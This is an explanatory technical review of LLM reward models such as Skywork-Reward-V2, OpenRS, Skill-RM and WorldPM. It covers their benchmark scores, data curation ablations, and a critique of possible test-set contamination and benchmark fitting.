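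On RM-Bench, the Llama model's lead over the Qwen3 model comes mostly from the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is better presented. It leads by 16.4 points on those (86.5 to 70.1) and by 5.1 on the easy ones. Even V2's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 54.8 on the hard comparisons, compared with 42.1 for Skywork's first-generation 27B model, v0.2.

On RewardBench 2, the largest improvement is in Precise Instruction Following, where the 40M variant scores 67.8 and the first-generation 27B v0.1 scores 40.3. Ties is the only domain where an earlier reward model still does better. LMUnit's smaller version scores 90.6 there, and the 40M variant scores 83.9.

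On PPE, Skywork's first 8B model picked worse answers from 32 candidates than from smaller sets. The V2 models pick better answers as the number of candidates grows, except for the 1.7B model on graduate-level science questions.

### What the curation contributed

To find out whether the careful labelling was worth the trouble, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the same growing pool of pairs with different kinds of filtering. The scores are averages over several benchmarks:

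| Treatment of the pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance, rejected pairs flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected pairs flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million pairs with their original labels did not lift the score above that of the model trained on the seed data. Flipping the labels of the pairs the filter rejected added four points when people had guided the filter, but almost nothing when they had not. This makes sense, because flipping helps only if the filter can identify the wrong labels.

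In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. Language models alone matched the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs, compared with 93% when they had human guidance and retrieved examples.

The human labels also helped more when annotators had more information and tools. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had the descriptions written by language models, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other tools. Differences below about half a point mean little here, since the three sets of pairs used in this test already differed by up to 0.6 points.

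An 8B model trained on an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, passed INF-ORM's average on six benchmarks after only 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. By comparison, a model trained on all the public datasets together, without curation, scored half a point lower than one trained on the best single dataset.

The 290,000 pairs had already been through the whole process, so another team could not get the same result just by picking that many public pairs. The averages also come from public benchmarks, so some of the gain could have come from contamination.

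### The same pairs on different backbones

Liu and colleagues trained other backbones on the curated pairs as well:

| Backbone | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE votes | PPE correctness | JudgeBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.0 | 78.1 | 86.1 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
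| Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.7 | 67.2 | 79.6 | 66.4 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 75.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B beats Qwen3 8B by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the gap there is barely convincing, but Llama also leads on the other tests. Gemma 2 9B's average is between the two. It is level with Qwen3 on RewardBench 2 and almost level with Llama on PPE.

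Llama models do not have this advantage below 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 4B is slightly ahead of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 1.7B is about three points ahead of Llama 3.2 1B. Moving from 3B to 8B adds 8.7 points to Llama's average, while moving from 4B to 8B adds only 1.5 to Qwen3's.

Liu and colleagues don't explain this. They used one learning rate for all the final runs, and it may have suited some backbones better than others. A bias towards text from a model's own family is an unlikely cause, since GPT-4o wrote both answers in every JudgeBench pair and most RM-Bench pairs. Contamination could also produce such a jump, because larger models memorise more of their training data, but it would have to affect Llama more than Qwen3.

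The Qwen2.5 result is surprisingly weak. Malik and colleagues had trained a Qwen2.5 7B reward model on about 350,000 pairs from Skywork's first dataset and the Tulu set, and it scored 73.3 on RewardBench 2. The same backbone scored only 67.2 when trained on Skywork's 26 million curated pairs. Malik and colleagues' method of selecting settings inflates their score somewhat, but probably not by six points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model trained on Skywork's new data scored 84.1, while theirs scored 72.8. The benefit of V2's data on RewardBench 2 therefore depends heavily on the backbone.

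### Few teams have measured V2 again

V2 appears in many later papers, but most of them reprint Skywork's figures. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) ranks the Qwen3 8B model well ahead of every other model in its comparison, which omits the V2 models built on Llama. Most of its baseline scores come from the V2 paper, and all six for the Qwen3 8B model are identical to Skywork's. Wang and colleagues, who had trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's v0.2 pairs, also reprint V2's RM-Bench scores. These tables show that researchers treat V2 as the leading baseline, but they add no evidence that its scores are right.

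Wang's own test of the 40M variant on JudgeBench, which gave 82% by the official average, is one of the few real checks. Another comes from Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*. Their team at Alibaba ran V2 on about 1,200 Chinese-language comparisons from PPE's human votes:

| Model | Accuracy on Chinese votes |
|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B | 79.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 76.4 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 69.4 |
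| INF-ORM 70B | 65.7 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 57.6 |

InternLM's 20B model had been one of the best reward models on Chinese prompts. V2 now leads it by ten points, although only about 2.5% of the pairs Skywork collected are in Chinese. Jia and colleagues marked some votes as labelling errors after language models and people checked them. This probably raised the scores, since InternLM's model scored only 64.6 on Chinese prompts in the original PPE paper. The comparison between models should still be fair, and it confirms V2's lead with a measurement made outside Skywork.

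### Which systems have passed V2

*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, named V2's 8B Llama model the leader of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026. By then, Jia and colleagues had published a higher score. Their system, OpenRS, appeared in February 2026. It instructs an ordinary language model to act as a judge, without training it for the job.

OpenRS first has the language model list the differences between two answers and write weighted criteria based on them. The model then scores the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program calculates the weighted average. With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and scores of 2, −1 and 0, the result is (10 − 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.7, so the first answer wins. OpenRS repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and accepts a winner only if the same answer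 wins both times.

Four months later, another Alibaba group with some of the same members published a related system, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It gives a language model a written evaluation procedure, checklists, reference material and tools, which the model uses as needed.

| Benchmark | V2 40M variant | Best rival score | Rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 86.5 | 90.7 | OpenRS with Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, China, February 2026) |
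| RM-Bench | 96.0 | 93.0 | OpenRS with Qwen3-235B |
| PPE votes | 79.8 | 75.7 | Skywork's panel of language-model judges (China, 2025) |
| PPE correctness | 87.2 | 89.6 | Skywork's panel of language-model judges |
| JudgeBench | 83.4 | 93.3 | OpenRS with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model |

All the systems that have ranked above V2 here are generative. In the comparisons by Jia, Chen and Wang, He and their colleagues, no other reward model that only returns a score comes close to the V2 models they include.

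On RewardBench 2, OpenRS leads the 40M variant by 4.2 points, well outside the margin of error. The lead requires the largest Qwen3 judge; with the four other large judges that Jia and colleagues tried, OpenRS scored between 83.7 and 85.8. The lead also depends on the general instructions for writing criteria, which they refined on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs separate from the benchmarks. With the original instructions, the largest judge scored 85.4. Skill-RM scored 85.0, ahead of V2's 8B Llama model but behind the 40M variant. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists a still higher score of 92.1 but doesn't name the model.

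Jia and colleagues also claim first place for OpenRS on RM-Bench, 0.2 points ahead of V2's 8B Llama model. Their comparison leaves out the 40M variant, which scores three points higher than OpenRS. Their claim on PPE votes covers only the Chinese comparisons, where OpenRS scored 82.3. They did not run the 40M variant on those comparisons, and it remains the leader on the full set of votes.

The panel that beats the 40M variant on PPE correctness combines the judgments of the language models Skywork used for labelling. It also scored 87.8 on JudgeBench. The panel does better than the 40M variant where answers are either right or wrong, but worse on human votes and RM-Bench. The variant also takes far less compute to run because it is a single 8B model.

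OpenRS's JudgeBench score needs the most caution. OpenRS scores 89.5 with the small Qwen3-8B as judge, while the same model reached only 72.4 in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* after being trained to reason before judging. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest one reason for the gap. Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B, a newer Alibaba model, scored 82.1 when given only the question and the two answers, and 89.7 when also given OpenRS's resources for individual questions, which can include reference material and the results of automatic checks. V2 was scored without such resources, so OpenRS's ten-point lead over it may partly reflect extra information.

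Without those resources, Skill-RM's best JudgeBench score is 85.2%, using the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The 40M variant scores 82% by the official average. On 350 pairs, a lead of about three points could be due to chance.

OpenRS and V2 are most directly comparable when both use Qwen3 8B. V2 leads by 3.1 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.9 on the Chinese votes, while OpenRS leads by 9.8 on RM-Bench and 16.1 on JudgeBench. With this small judge, OpenRS is especially weak on the exact-instruction part of RewardBench 2, where it gets only 26.9% right.

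Ordinary language models have also closed much of the gap. Qwen3.5-27B, used as a judge without any special procedure, scores 81.1 on RewardBench 2, 89.8 on RM-Bench and 80.8 on JudgeBench. V2's 8B Llama model scores 84.1, 92.8 and 80.0 on the same benchmarks. GPT-4o, the standard comparison when V2 came out, scored 64.9, 73.1 and 59.8.

V2's remaining advantage is that it needs less compute. It scores each answer in one pass through a small model, while OpenRS needs a large model to write out criteria and verdicts twice for every pair. This difference matters in reinforcement learning, which requires judging enormous numbers of answers. Jia and colleagues reduce the computation by comparing each answer with one reference answer instead of with all the others.

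### Newer tests

V2 does much worse on some later benchmarks. IF-RewardBench tests whether a judge can rank several answers by how well they follow instructions. It measures agreement with the correct ranking by Kendall correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. V2's 8B Llama model scored 0.133, compared with 0.513 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. If there are no ties, V2 put about 57% of pairs in the right order and Gemini about 76%. V2 was still the best of the four conventional reward models tested, but it did not repeat its strong RewardBench 2 result on exact instructions.

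RubricBench contains pairs of answers in which superficial features often favour the wrong one. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.0% for V2's 8B Llama model, where guessing would give 50%. Stronger language models scored about the same when they judged directly, with 61.1% for GPT-5.4 and 57.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, so V2 shares this difficulty with general-purpose judges. The score of gpt-oss-120b rose from 55.2% to 83.1% when it was given criteria written by people for each question.

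On WEval, a writing benchmark from April 2026, V2's Qwen3 8B model scores 82.5 and its Llama 8B model 75.4, according to Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on WEval* page. The older Qwen2.5 7B, used as an ordinary judge, scores higher than both at 85.4. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the Llama model's large lead on the 2024 and 2025 benchmarks does not extend to judging writing.

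## Whether Skywork-Reward-V2 learned the test sets

V2 beat earlier open reward models on the benchmarks that existed when Skywork built it, but did less well on several newer ones. One possible reason is that questions from the older benchmarks were in its training data. Another is that Skywork chose training data that suited those benchmarks. Zhilin Wang raised both possibilities in July 2025, the month V2 came out, in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*.

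His experiment is fairly good evidence that the 40M variant relies too much on the format of one group of JudgeBench questions. The evidence against V2's ordinary 8B Llama model is much weaker, and its results on newly collected questions suggest most of its improvement is real.

Wang is a senior applied scientist at Nvidia, according to the company's *Zhilin Wang* page. He is also first author of the paper behind one of Nvidia's reward models, Nemotron-70B, which V2's 8B Llama model beat on every benchmark in Skywork's comparison. He therefore had an interest in finding fault with V2. But Skywork's models are free to download, so anyone can repeat his test.

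### Why Wang doubted the scores

Wang first thought that V2 might have made it pointless to train other reward models. He became suspicious partly because V2 improved on all seven benchmarks, even the original RewardBench, where scores were already high. Skywork had published the first generation's training data but not V2's. The July paper also did not report training a language model with V2, a test that Wang considers standard in papers on reward models.

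He also thought it odd that one model should excel at both PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2, because scores on the two have a correlation of only 0.03 in Skywork's own analysis. But a single unusual model can produce such a low correlation, which weakens this argument. Across the eight earlier reward models in Liu and colleagues' main results table, the correlation is 0.80. Adding QRM-Gemma, which tied for first on RewardBench 2 but came last on votes, lowers it to 0.07.

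Wang offered three possible explanations for V2's scores. Skywork might have become better at selecting public data that suits the benchmarks. Test questions might have ended up in the training data, since the prompts and answers for six of the seven benchmarks were public by October 2024. Or the Llama backbone might already have been trained on some of the test material, and the preference data then brought out what it had learned.

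### Removing an unnecessary instruction

Without access to the data, Wang looked for an indirect sign of fitting to JudgeBench. He used its 154 knowledge pairs, which come from the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench ends each question by asking for the answer's letter to be written five times in a row (e.g. KKKKK), probably to help a program find the answer. MMLU-Pro doesn't include this instruction.

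Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still gave its chosen letter once, so the edit did not change which answer was right. A reward model that judges the content should score about the same before and after.

| Model | Original (%) | After the edit (%) | Drop in points | Drop in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 40M variant | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
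| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |

All five models lost some accuracy. Skywork released v0.1 in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared, so v0.1's drop is a reasonable baseline for effects of the edit that don't come from having learned the test set. For example, the repeated letter may make an answer's conclusion easier to pick up. The 40M variant lost about eight points more than v0.1 did.

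Chance could explain part of the difference. Wang gives only each model's net loss, which may hide pairs that changed from wrong to right. If there were none, the gap of 14 pairs between the two V2 Llama models is nearly three standard errors, but if there were ten for each model, it is less than two. Repeating the unedited test also gives slightly different results. In Wang's run, the ordinary 8B Llama model got 115 pairs right, while Liu and colleagues report a percentage that corresponds to 118. The larger drop for the 40M variant is probably real, but 154 pairs are too few to be certain.

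If the edit's effect is real, it removes the 40M variant's advantage over the ordinary 8B Llama model on JudgeBench. Using Wang's scores for the edited knowledge subset and Skywork's scores for the other three, the 40M variant gets 266 of 350 pairs right and the ordinary model gets 265, or about 76% each.

### What the drop can show

The main difference between the two V2 Llama models is the 14 million flipped pairs in the 40M variant's training set, so those pairs are the most obvious possible explanation for any difference in their JudgeBench scores. They may have included JudgeBench questions or other questions in the same format.

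A more innocent explanation is that the training data taught the model false cues, such as text format. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to do this, and the flipped pool may well contain such pairs, since the team did not check it closely. However, the 40M variant does extremely well on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where formatting favours the wrong answer. A general bias towards formatting should have lowered that score, so the problem seems to be narrower.

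The test would also miss some kinds of contamination, because a reward model that had memorised the questions and their right answers could still recognise them after the edit. The small drop for the ordinary 8B Llama model therefore doesn't prove that its training data was clean. Wang distinguishes fitting to JudgeBench's format from fitting to MMLU-Pro, and calls his design imperfect.

Still, the ordinary model scored 70.1 after the edit, while the two first-generation models on the same backbone scored 53.0 and 53.9. JudgeBench's answer format cannot explain a gap of 16 or 17 points. The model may have learned useful facts from its training data, about 40% of which concerns finding information. It may also have seen MMLU-Pro questions in another form, and Wang's test could not detect that.

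The experiment also does not cover JudgeBench's other 196 pairs, which are on logic, mathematics and code. Some results on these pairs are the hardest to explain for a model that does no written reasoning. Researchers could run a similar test by renaming the people in a logic puzzle or the variables in a program and checking whether the score falls.

### The comparison between Llama and Qwen

When trained on the same data, Llama 3.1 8B beats Qwen3 8B by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. In his argument about the backbone, Wang gave these leads as 13.4 and 10 points, but his figures compare the 40M variant of the Llama model with a Qwen3 model trained only on the 26 million curated pairs. His third figure, an average lead of 6.4 points over seven benchmarks, is a fair comparison because it uses the ordinary Llama model.

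The corrected gaps are still large, but Gemma 2 9B, another 2024 backbone, also beats Qwen3 8B on both tests when trained on the same data. If the gaps exist because test material was already in the backbones' training data, that material must have raised the scores of both Google's and Meta's models more than those of Alibaba's newer one.

### What Skywork's filters could catch

To limit contamination, Liu and colleagues deleted any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. They used a script that RewardBench's first author had written to check preference data. For the human-labelled gold pairs, they report a stricter rule that allowed no overlap.

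A run of 13 words is a fairly loose standard, since Skywork had used runs of about seven words to clean the first generation's data. The longer run produces fewer false alarms but misses more reworded questions. For instance, a ten-word exam question with its short options reordered might contain no 13-word match. Wang notes that a language model can easily paraphrase a question, and that even writing "a." instead of "A)" can break a match.

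The revised version of Skywork's paper adds a broader check for shared runs of 5 to 13 words. Short runs produce many accidental matches, so Liu and colleagues had a large Qwen3 model review them, and it found no real contamination among the new matches. The review took place after V2's release, because that version of Qwen3 only came out later in July 2025. The check makes it less likely that the training data contains verbatim copies of benchmark prompts, but a search for shared words can't find a thorough paraphrase.

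The filter is also relevant to Wang's experiment. The sentence asking for the repeated letter is 15 words long, so the filter should have flagged every training prompt that contained it, even one with a different question. But a reviewer might dismiss a match on a stock instruction as a common phrase. Liu and colleagues judged about 23% of the matches in their first round to be false positives, and they appear to have kept those pairs.

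Prompts that use JudgeBench's format but none of its questions could have stayed in the data that way. Skywork could test this explanation by searching its 40 million pairs for that sentence.

### Test scores during development

A team can also fit its data to a benchmark without including any test items. Liu and colleagues measured the average score on six public benchmarks as their dataset grew. If they kept changes that raised this average and dropped those that didn't, some of V2's gain on those benchmarks would come from that selection.

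It is unclear how much the benchmark scores influenced the team's decisions. The team chose between versions of each reward model by agreement with its own gold labels, not by benchmark scores. However, the experiment that showed the value of flipping rejected pairs used the benchmark average, and the 40M variant applies that result. The paper also advises other teams to set a target for the six-benchmark average and to stop adding data when the gains become small.

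Liu and colleagues had also looked at pairs from several test sets and noticed that one answer was usually clearly better. Their annotators gave priority to objective pairs with little room for disagreement. Such pairs are easier to label correctly, but prioritizing them also makes the training data more like the tests.

Choosing the best of several versions would not by itself produce gains as large as V2's. If ten versions differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would score about 0.8 points above the average. Choosing whole categories of data to suit the tests could have a larger effect.

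RewardBench 2 offers a partial check because it came out after Skywork made these measurements. It appeared about a month before V2, after most of the nine months of annotation. Malik and colleagues drew most of its prompts from unpublished conversations, so public datasets are unlikely to contain them.

The table compares two reward models with the same backbone. "Errors removed" is the share of the first-generation model's errors that V2 eliminated.

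| Benchmark | 8B v0.2 | V2 Llama 8B | Errors removed | Further gain of the 40M variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1 | 96.4 | 48% | 1.4 |
| PPE votes | 62.2 | 77.3 | 40% | 2.5 |
| PPE correctness | 62.5 | 83.4 | 56% | 3.8 |
| RMB | 66.6 | 86.4 | 59% | 2.9 |
| RM-Bench | 72.1 | 92.8 | 74% | 3.2 |
| JudgeBench | 62.9 | 80.0 | 46% | 3.4 |
| **RewardBench 2** | 71.8 | 84.1 | 44% | 2.4 |

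The older model's RM-Bench score comes from the notes Liu and colleagues published with V2's code, because the 64.7 in their paper is probably an error. In those notes, Skywork's 27B v0.2 scores 70.0 and InternLM's 20B scores 68.3. The paper ranks InternLM's model higher, so the overall RM-Bench ranking of the two is less certain than it suggests.

V2 cut errors on RewardBench 2 by 44%, about the same share as on JudgeBench and the original RewardBench. If it had mainly memorised the six older tests, it should have improved little on the new one. The extra data in the 40M variant added 2.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with an average of 2.9 on the other six tests. The variant's weakness on JudgeBench's knowledge questions therefore does not seem typical of its overall results.

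The improvement on RewardBench 2 is also largest where the first generation was weak. V2's 8B Llama model scored 23.7 points higher than Skywork's 8B v0.1 on Precise Instruction Following and almost 15 points higher on both Factuality and Math. All three domains use the unpublished prompts. The gains were only two to three and a half points on Safety and Focus, where the older model already scored above 93.

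RewardBench 2 is not fully independent, however. Some of its domains descend from the first RewardBench, so data chosen to suit the older test could help on the newer one. Skywork also had a few weeks when it could have tried different final versions on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2 removed a smaller share of errors on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench, RMB and PPE correctness. This could mean the model was partly fitted to those three tests, but RewardBench 2's harder format could also explain the difference.

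### Human agreement and reinforcement learning

The revised paper adds two tests that do not depend on public reward-model benchmarks. In the first, Liu and colleagues compared V2 with human judgements on a preference set that they had kept private:

| Model | Agreement with people (%) | PPE votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B | 81.2 | 77.3 |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 75.6 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 67.7 |
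| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 71.0 | 67.6 |

The 8B Llama model leads GPT-4o by 6.9 points on the private set and by 9.6 on PPE's public votes. The smaller private lead would be consistent with V2 having fitted slightly to the public test, but the size of the private set is unknown, so the difference may be noise. The private set probably also favours V2. If its labels came from the same annotators and guidelines as the training data, V2, unlike GPT-4o, had already learned their standards.

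For the second test, the team trained two small language models by reinforcement learning, using a different reward model each time. The figures are averages over four chat evaluations, two versions of ArenaHard plus MT-Bench and WildBench:

| Reward model used for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
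| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| *Developer's own chat version* | 40.2 | 51.2 |

V2's 8B Llama reward model produced better results than the older 27B model, by 6.5 points when the language model was Llama and 3.3 when it was Qwen. The comparison with the older 8B model is more informative because the two reward models share a backbone. V2 did better by 9.3 points with Llama and 6.4 with Qwen. A match between the reward model and the language model can't explain this advantage, because both reward models match equally well and the advantage also appears with Qwen.

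These results answer Wang's complaint that nobody had shown V2 to be useful for training, although the evidence still comes from Skywork. Skywork took the training prompts from its own preference data, which gives V2 an advantage because it had learned from similar prompts. Language models grade all four chat evaluations, and their preferences may overlap with those of the language models that labelled V2's data. The paper gives one result for each combination, without a range for chance variation. The lead over Meta's chat model is only 0.7 points, and Meta's model is ahead on the older version of ArenaHard.

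*Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the version of the paper accepted for ICLR 2026, mentions strong downstream performance in its abstract, unlike the July 2025 version.

The 40M variant appears in neither test. Skywork therefore has direct evidence that its ordinary 8B model is useful, but none for the 40M variant, which is its top scorer and did worst in Wang's experiment. In the notes with the code, Liu and colleagues advise against using the variant in finished products and recommend the ordinary 8B Llama model for most purposes.

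### Unreleased data and closed tests

Releasing the training data would allow a much better check than Wang's. Other researchers could search it for paraphrases, remove any suspicious pairs and retrain the 8B model to see whether its scores fell. In July 2025 Wang reported that Skywork had no plans to release the data. A reader asked on the paper's discussion page whether Liu and colleagues would publish it, and the question still had no reply in May 2026. The paper describes the sources as open to redistribution, so licensing does not appear to be the obstacle.

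Wang argues that the current system penalises developers who publish their data. Outsiders can find contamination in public data, as they did with Skywork's v0.1, but they are unlikely to find it in data that a developer keeps private. He compares this to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and honest sellers eventually leave.

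Wang's quickest remedy is for leaderboards to label each model as open-source, open-weight or closed, and to reserve "open-source" for models whose training data is public. RewardBench already had a warning flag for known contamination, but such a flag gives developers another reason to hide their data. His labels would avoid this by showing which models have undisclosed training data. They would also reflect well on Nvidia, which publishes its HelpSteer preference data.

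He also proposes benchmarks with secret questions, like the SEAL leaderboard run by the company Scale AI. This would be easy to arrange for open models such as V2, because the organisers could download the weights and run the test themselves. However, outsiders could not check the questions or labels, so researchers would have to trust the organisers to find mistakes. The benchmark would also still need new questions from time to time, since developers can learn from repeated scores even when they never see the test.

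Finally, Wang suggests training a standard language model with each reward model and comparing the results. That would measure usefulness more directly, but he concedes it would take a lot of resources. The Berkeley team's experiment for PPE, for example, needed nine training runs and more than 12,000 human votes.

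## WorldPM from Qwen and POLAR from Shanghai AI Laboratory

WorldPM and POLAR, two other Chinese reward models from 2025, are harder to rank than V2 because Alibaba's Qwen team altered several benchmarks before testing WorldPM on them, and POLAR needs a reference answer, which the leaderboards don't include. But the POLAR team ran a test close to the one Zhilin Wang had asked for, training four language models with each of seven reward models, including Skywork's and InternLM's first generation.

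### Which reward models are Qwen's own

Many reward models, including Skywork's V2 Qwen3 series, BTRM-Qwen2-7B and RM-R1, have "Qwen" in their names only because their developers started from one of Alibaba's open language models. Their scores depend heavily on what those developers did. Two 32B versions of RM-R1, built on differently trained Qwen models, score 79.1 and 83.9 on RM-Bench in the table by Liu and colleagues.

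The Qwen team's own main release is WorldPM-72B, from May 2025. Anyone can download the base model from Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* page, along with versions fine-tuned on three sets of preference pairs: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000).

### Training on forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced paid annotation with votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They paired replies to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as better. If the person who asked the question had accepted a reply, that counted as one extra vote. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

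The Qwen team chose StackExchange for WorldPM after a trial with 800,000 preference pairs from each of three sites. A 7B model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training on StackExchange's mathematics forum alone gave 83.3, so what the model learned from the votes was not specific to the topic. Pairs separated by one or two votes worked about as well as pairs with large margins.

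### WorldPM's scores

The paper shows the base model's results mostly as graphs but lists the fine-tuned versions' scores by subset. The first three rows below are averages of those subset scores. The other Qwen-tested rows are the paper's own averages.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench (altered) | PPE votes | PPE correctness (altered) | RMB (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B, HelpSteer2 | 92.2 | 79.4 | 65.5 | 70.3 | 73.8 |
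| WorldPM-72B, UltraFeedback | 90.2 | 78.4 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| WorldPM-72B, RLHFlow | 88.5 | 81.3 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, an earlier Qwen model | 91.9 | 84.5 | 63.7 | 72.8 | 72.3 |
| Athene 70B | 88.3 | 79.4 | 66.4 | 70.5 | 80.7 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 89.8 | 75.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| *ArmoRM 8B in Skywork's comparison* | 90.4 | 69.2 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 64.6 |

On RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues used only the original version of each answer, which removes the easy and hard comparisons. On RMB, they used pairs and left out the harder best-of-N questions. On PPE's programming questions, they dropped Claude 3 Haiku's answers because its correct answers were usually shorter.

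ArmoRM's two rows show roughly how much these changes affect scores. Its scores on RewardBench and PPE votes barely differ, but it scores 3.7 to 7.7 points higher on Qwen's versions of the other three tests.

WorldPM's best version scores an ordinary 92.2 on RewardBench, just below Skywork's 8B v0.1 (92.5), which ranks 11th of the 24 earlier models in Skywork's comparison. WorldPM does better on PPE, where the RLHFlow version scores 68.3 on votes, above the best first-generation score of 63.6. Its 74.4 on correctness probably corresponds to 71 to 73 under the normal rules, still well above InternLM's 20B (63.0). V2's 8B Llama model beats it by about nine points or more on both votes and correctness.

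The RM-Bench figure is best compared with the normal scores of older models, such as InternLM's 20B (74.2) and Skywork's 27B v0.2 (71.9). The altered test can't measure how WorldPM would do when the wrong answer is better presented, the condition in which those two models differed most.

The order of the three WorldPM versions depends on the test. The RLHFlow version comes last on RewardBench and RMB but first on RM-Bench and both halves of PPE. It loses most of its RewardBench points on Safety, where it scores 83.2, compared with 91.4 for the HelpSteer2 version.

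The paper's main tables show higher scores, such as 94.5 on RewardBench for the HelpSteer2 version. These are not comparable with leaderboard scores because they include a correction for length and Markdown whose weights the team fitted to the test's own labels. The paper has no JudgeBench or RewardBench 2 scores, and nobody else seems to have published any.

Forum training helped most when there was little other data. It raised the average on PPE correctness by 4.9 points with HelpSteer2, 3.6 with UltraFeedback and 1.6 with RLHFlow, compared with fine-tuning an ordinary Qwen2.5 72B on the same pairs. But Qwen's earlier reward model beats all three WorldPM versions on RM-Bench and two of them on PPE correctness.

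### What improved with scale

Wang and colleagues sorted 12 test sets into three groups and measured how the test loss changed with more data and larger models:

- **Adversarial tests**, in which the wrong answer looks good, improved steadily at every model size. They include Chat Hard's LLMBar questions and RM-Bench's chat section.
- **Objective tests**, with checkable answers, improved consistently only for the 72B model. The 1.5B model improved on none of them. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, including graduate-level science.
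- **Subjective tests**, based on Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's human ratings and GPT-4's preferences, soon stopped improving or got worse. The 72B model was no clearer a winner over the 7B than chance might produce.

The team attributes this to style. Early in training, the model picked the better reply 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Further training mostly improved the second figure, so the model relied less on length. Arena voters and GPT-4 tend to favour longer answers, so a model that stops favouring them can score lower with these judges even if its judgement has improved.

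This explains part of the result. After correction for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B on subjective tests overall, though it stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's preferences. More training data still didn't help. The correction also made little difference on HelpSteer2, where scores had stalled too, so something other than length and Markdown must be involved.

The finding fits the split between PPE's two halves, where a model's rank on votes is a weak predictor of its rank on correctness. Subjective scores can still rise. Fine-tuning on RLHFlow's pairs gave much better results on Arena votes than fine-tuning on HelpSteer2's, and V2's gain was far larger. Forum votes may be the wrong data for raising subjective scores.

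Qwen also used WorldPM in its reinforcement learning. A language model trained with a WorldPM-based reward model scored higher on all five of Qwen's internal tests than one trained with an otherwise similar reward model. The gains range from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on code, although the abstract reports them as 4% to 8%.

### Qwen's 2026 reward model

The Qwen team's next general-purpose reward model seems to be the generative one in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from February 2026. It lists its reasons before choosing between two answers. During training, another language model compares those reasons with ones that human experts gave. The reward for the choice is multiplied by the reward for the reasons, so a correct choice with no matching reasons gets no reward.

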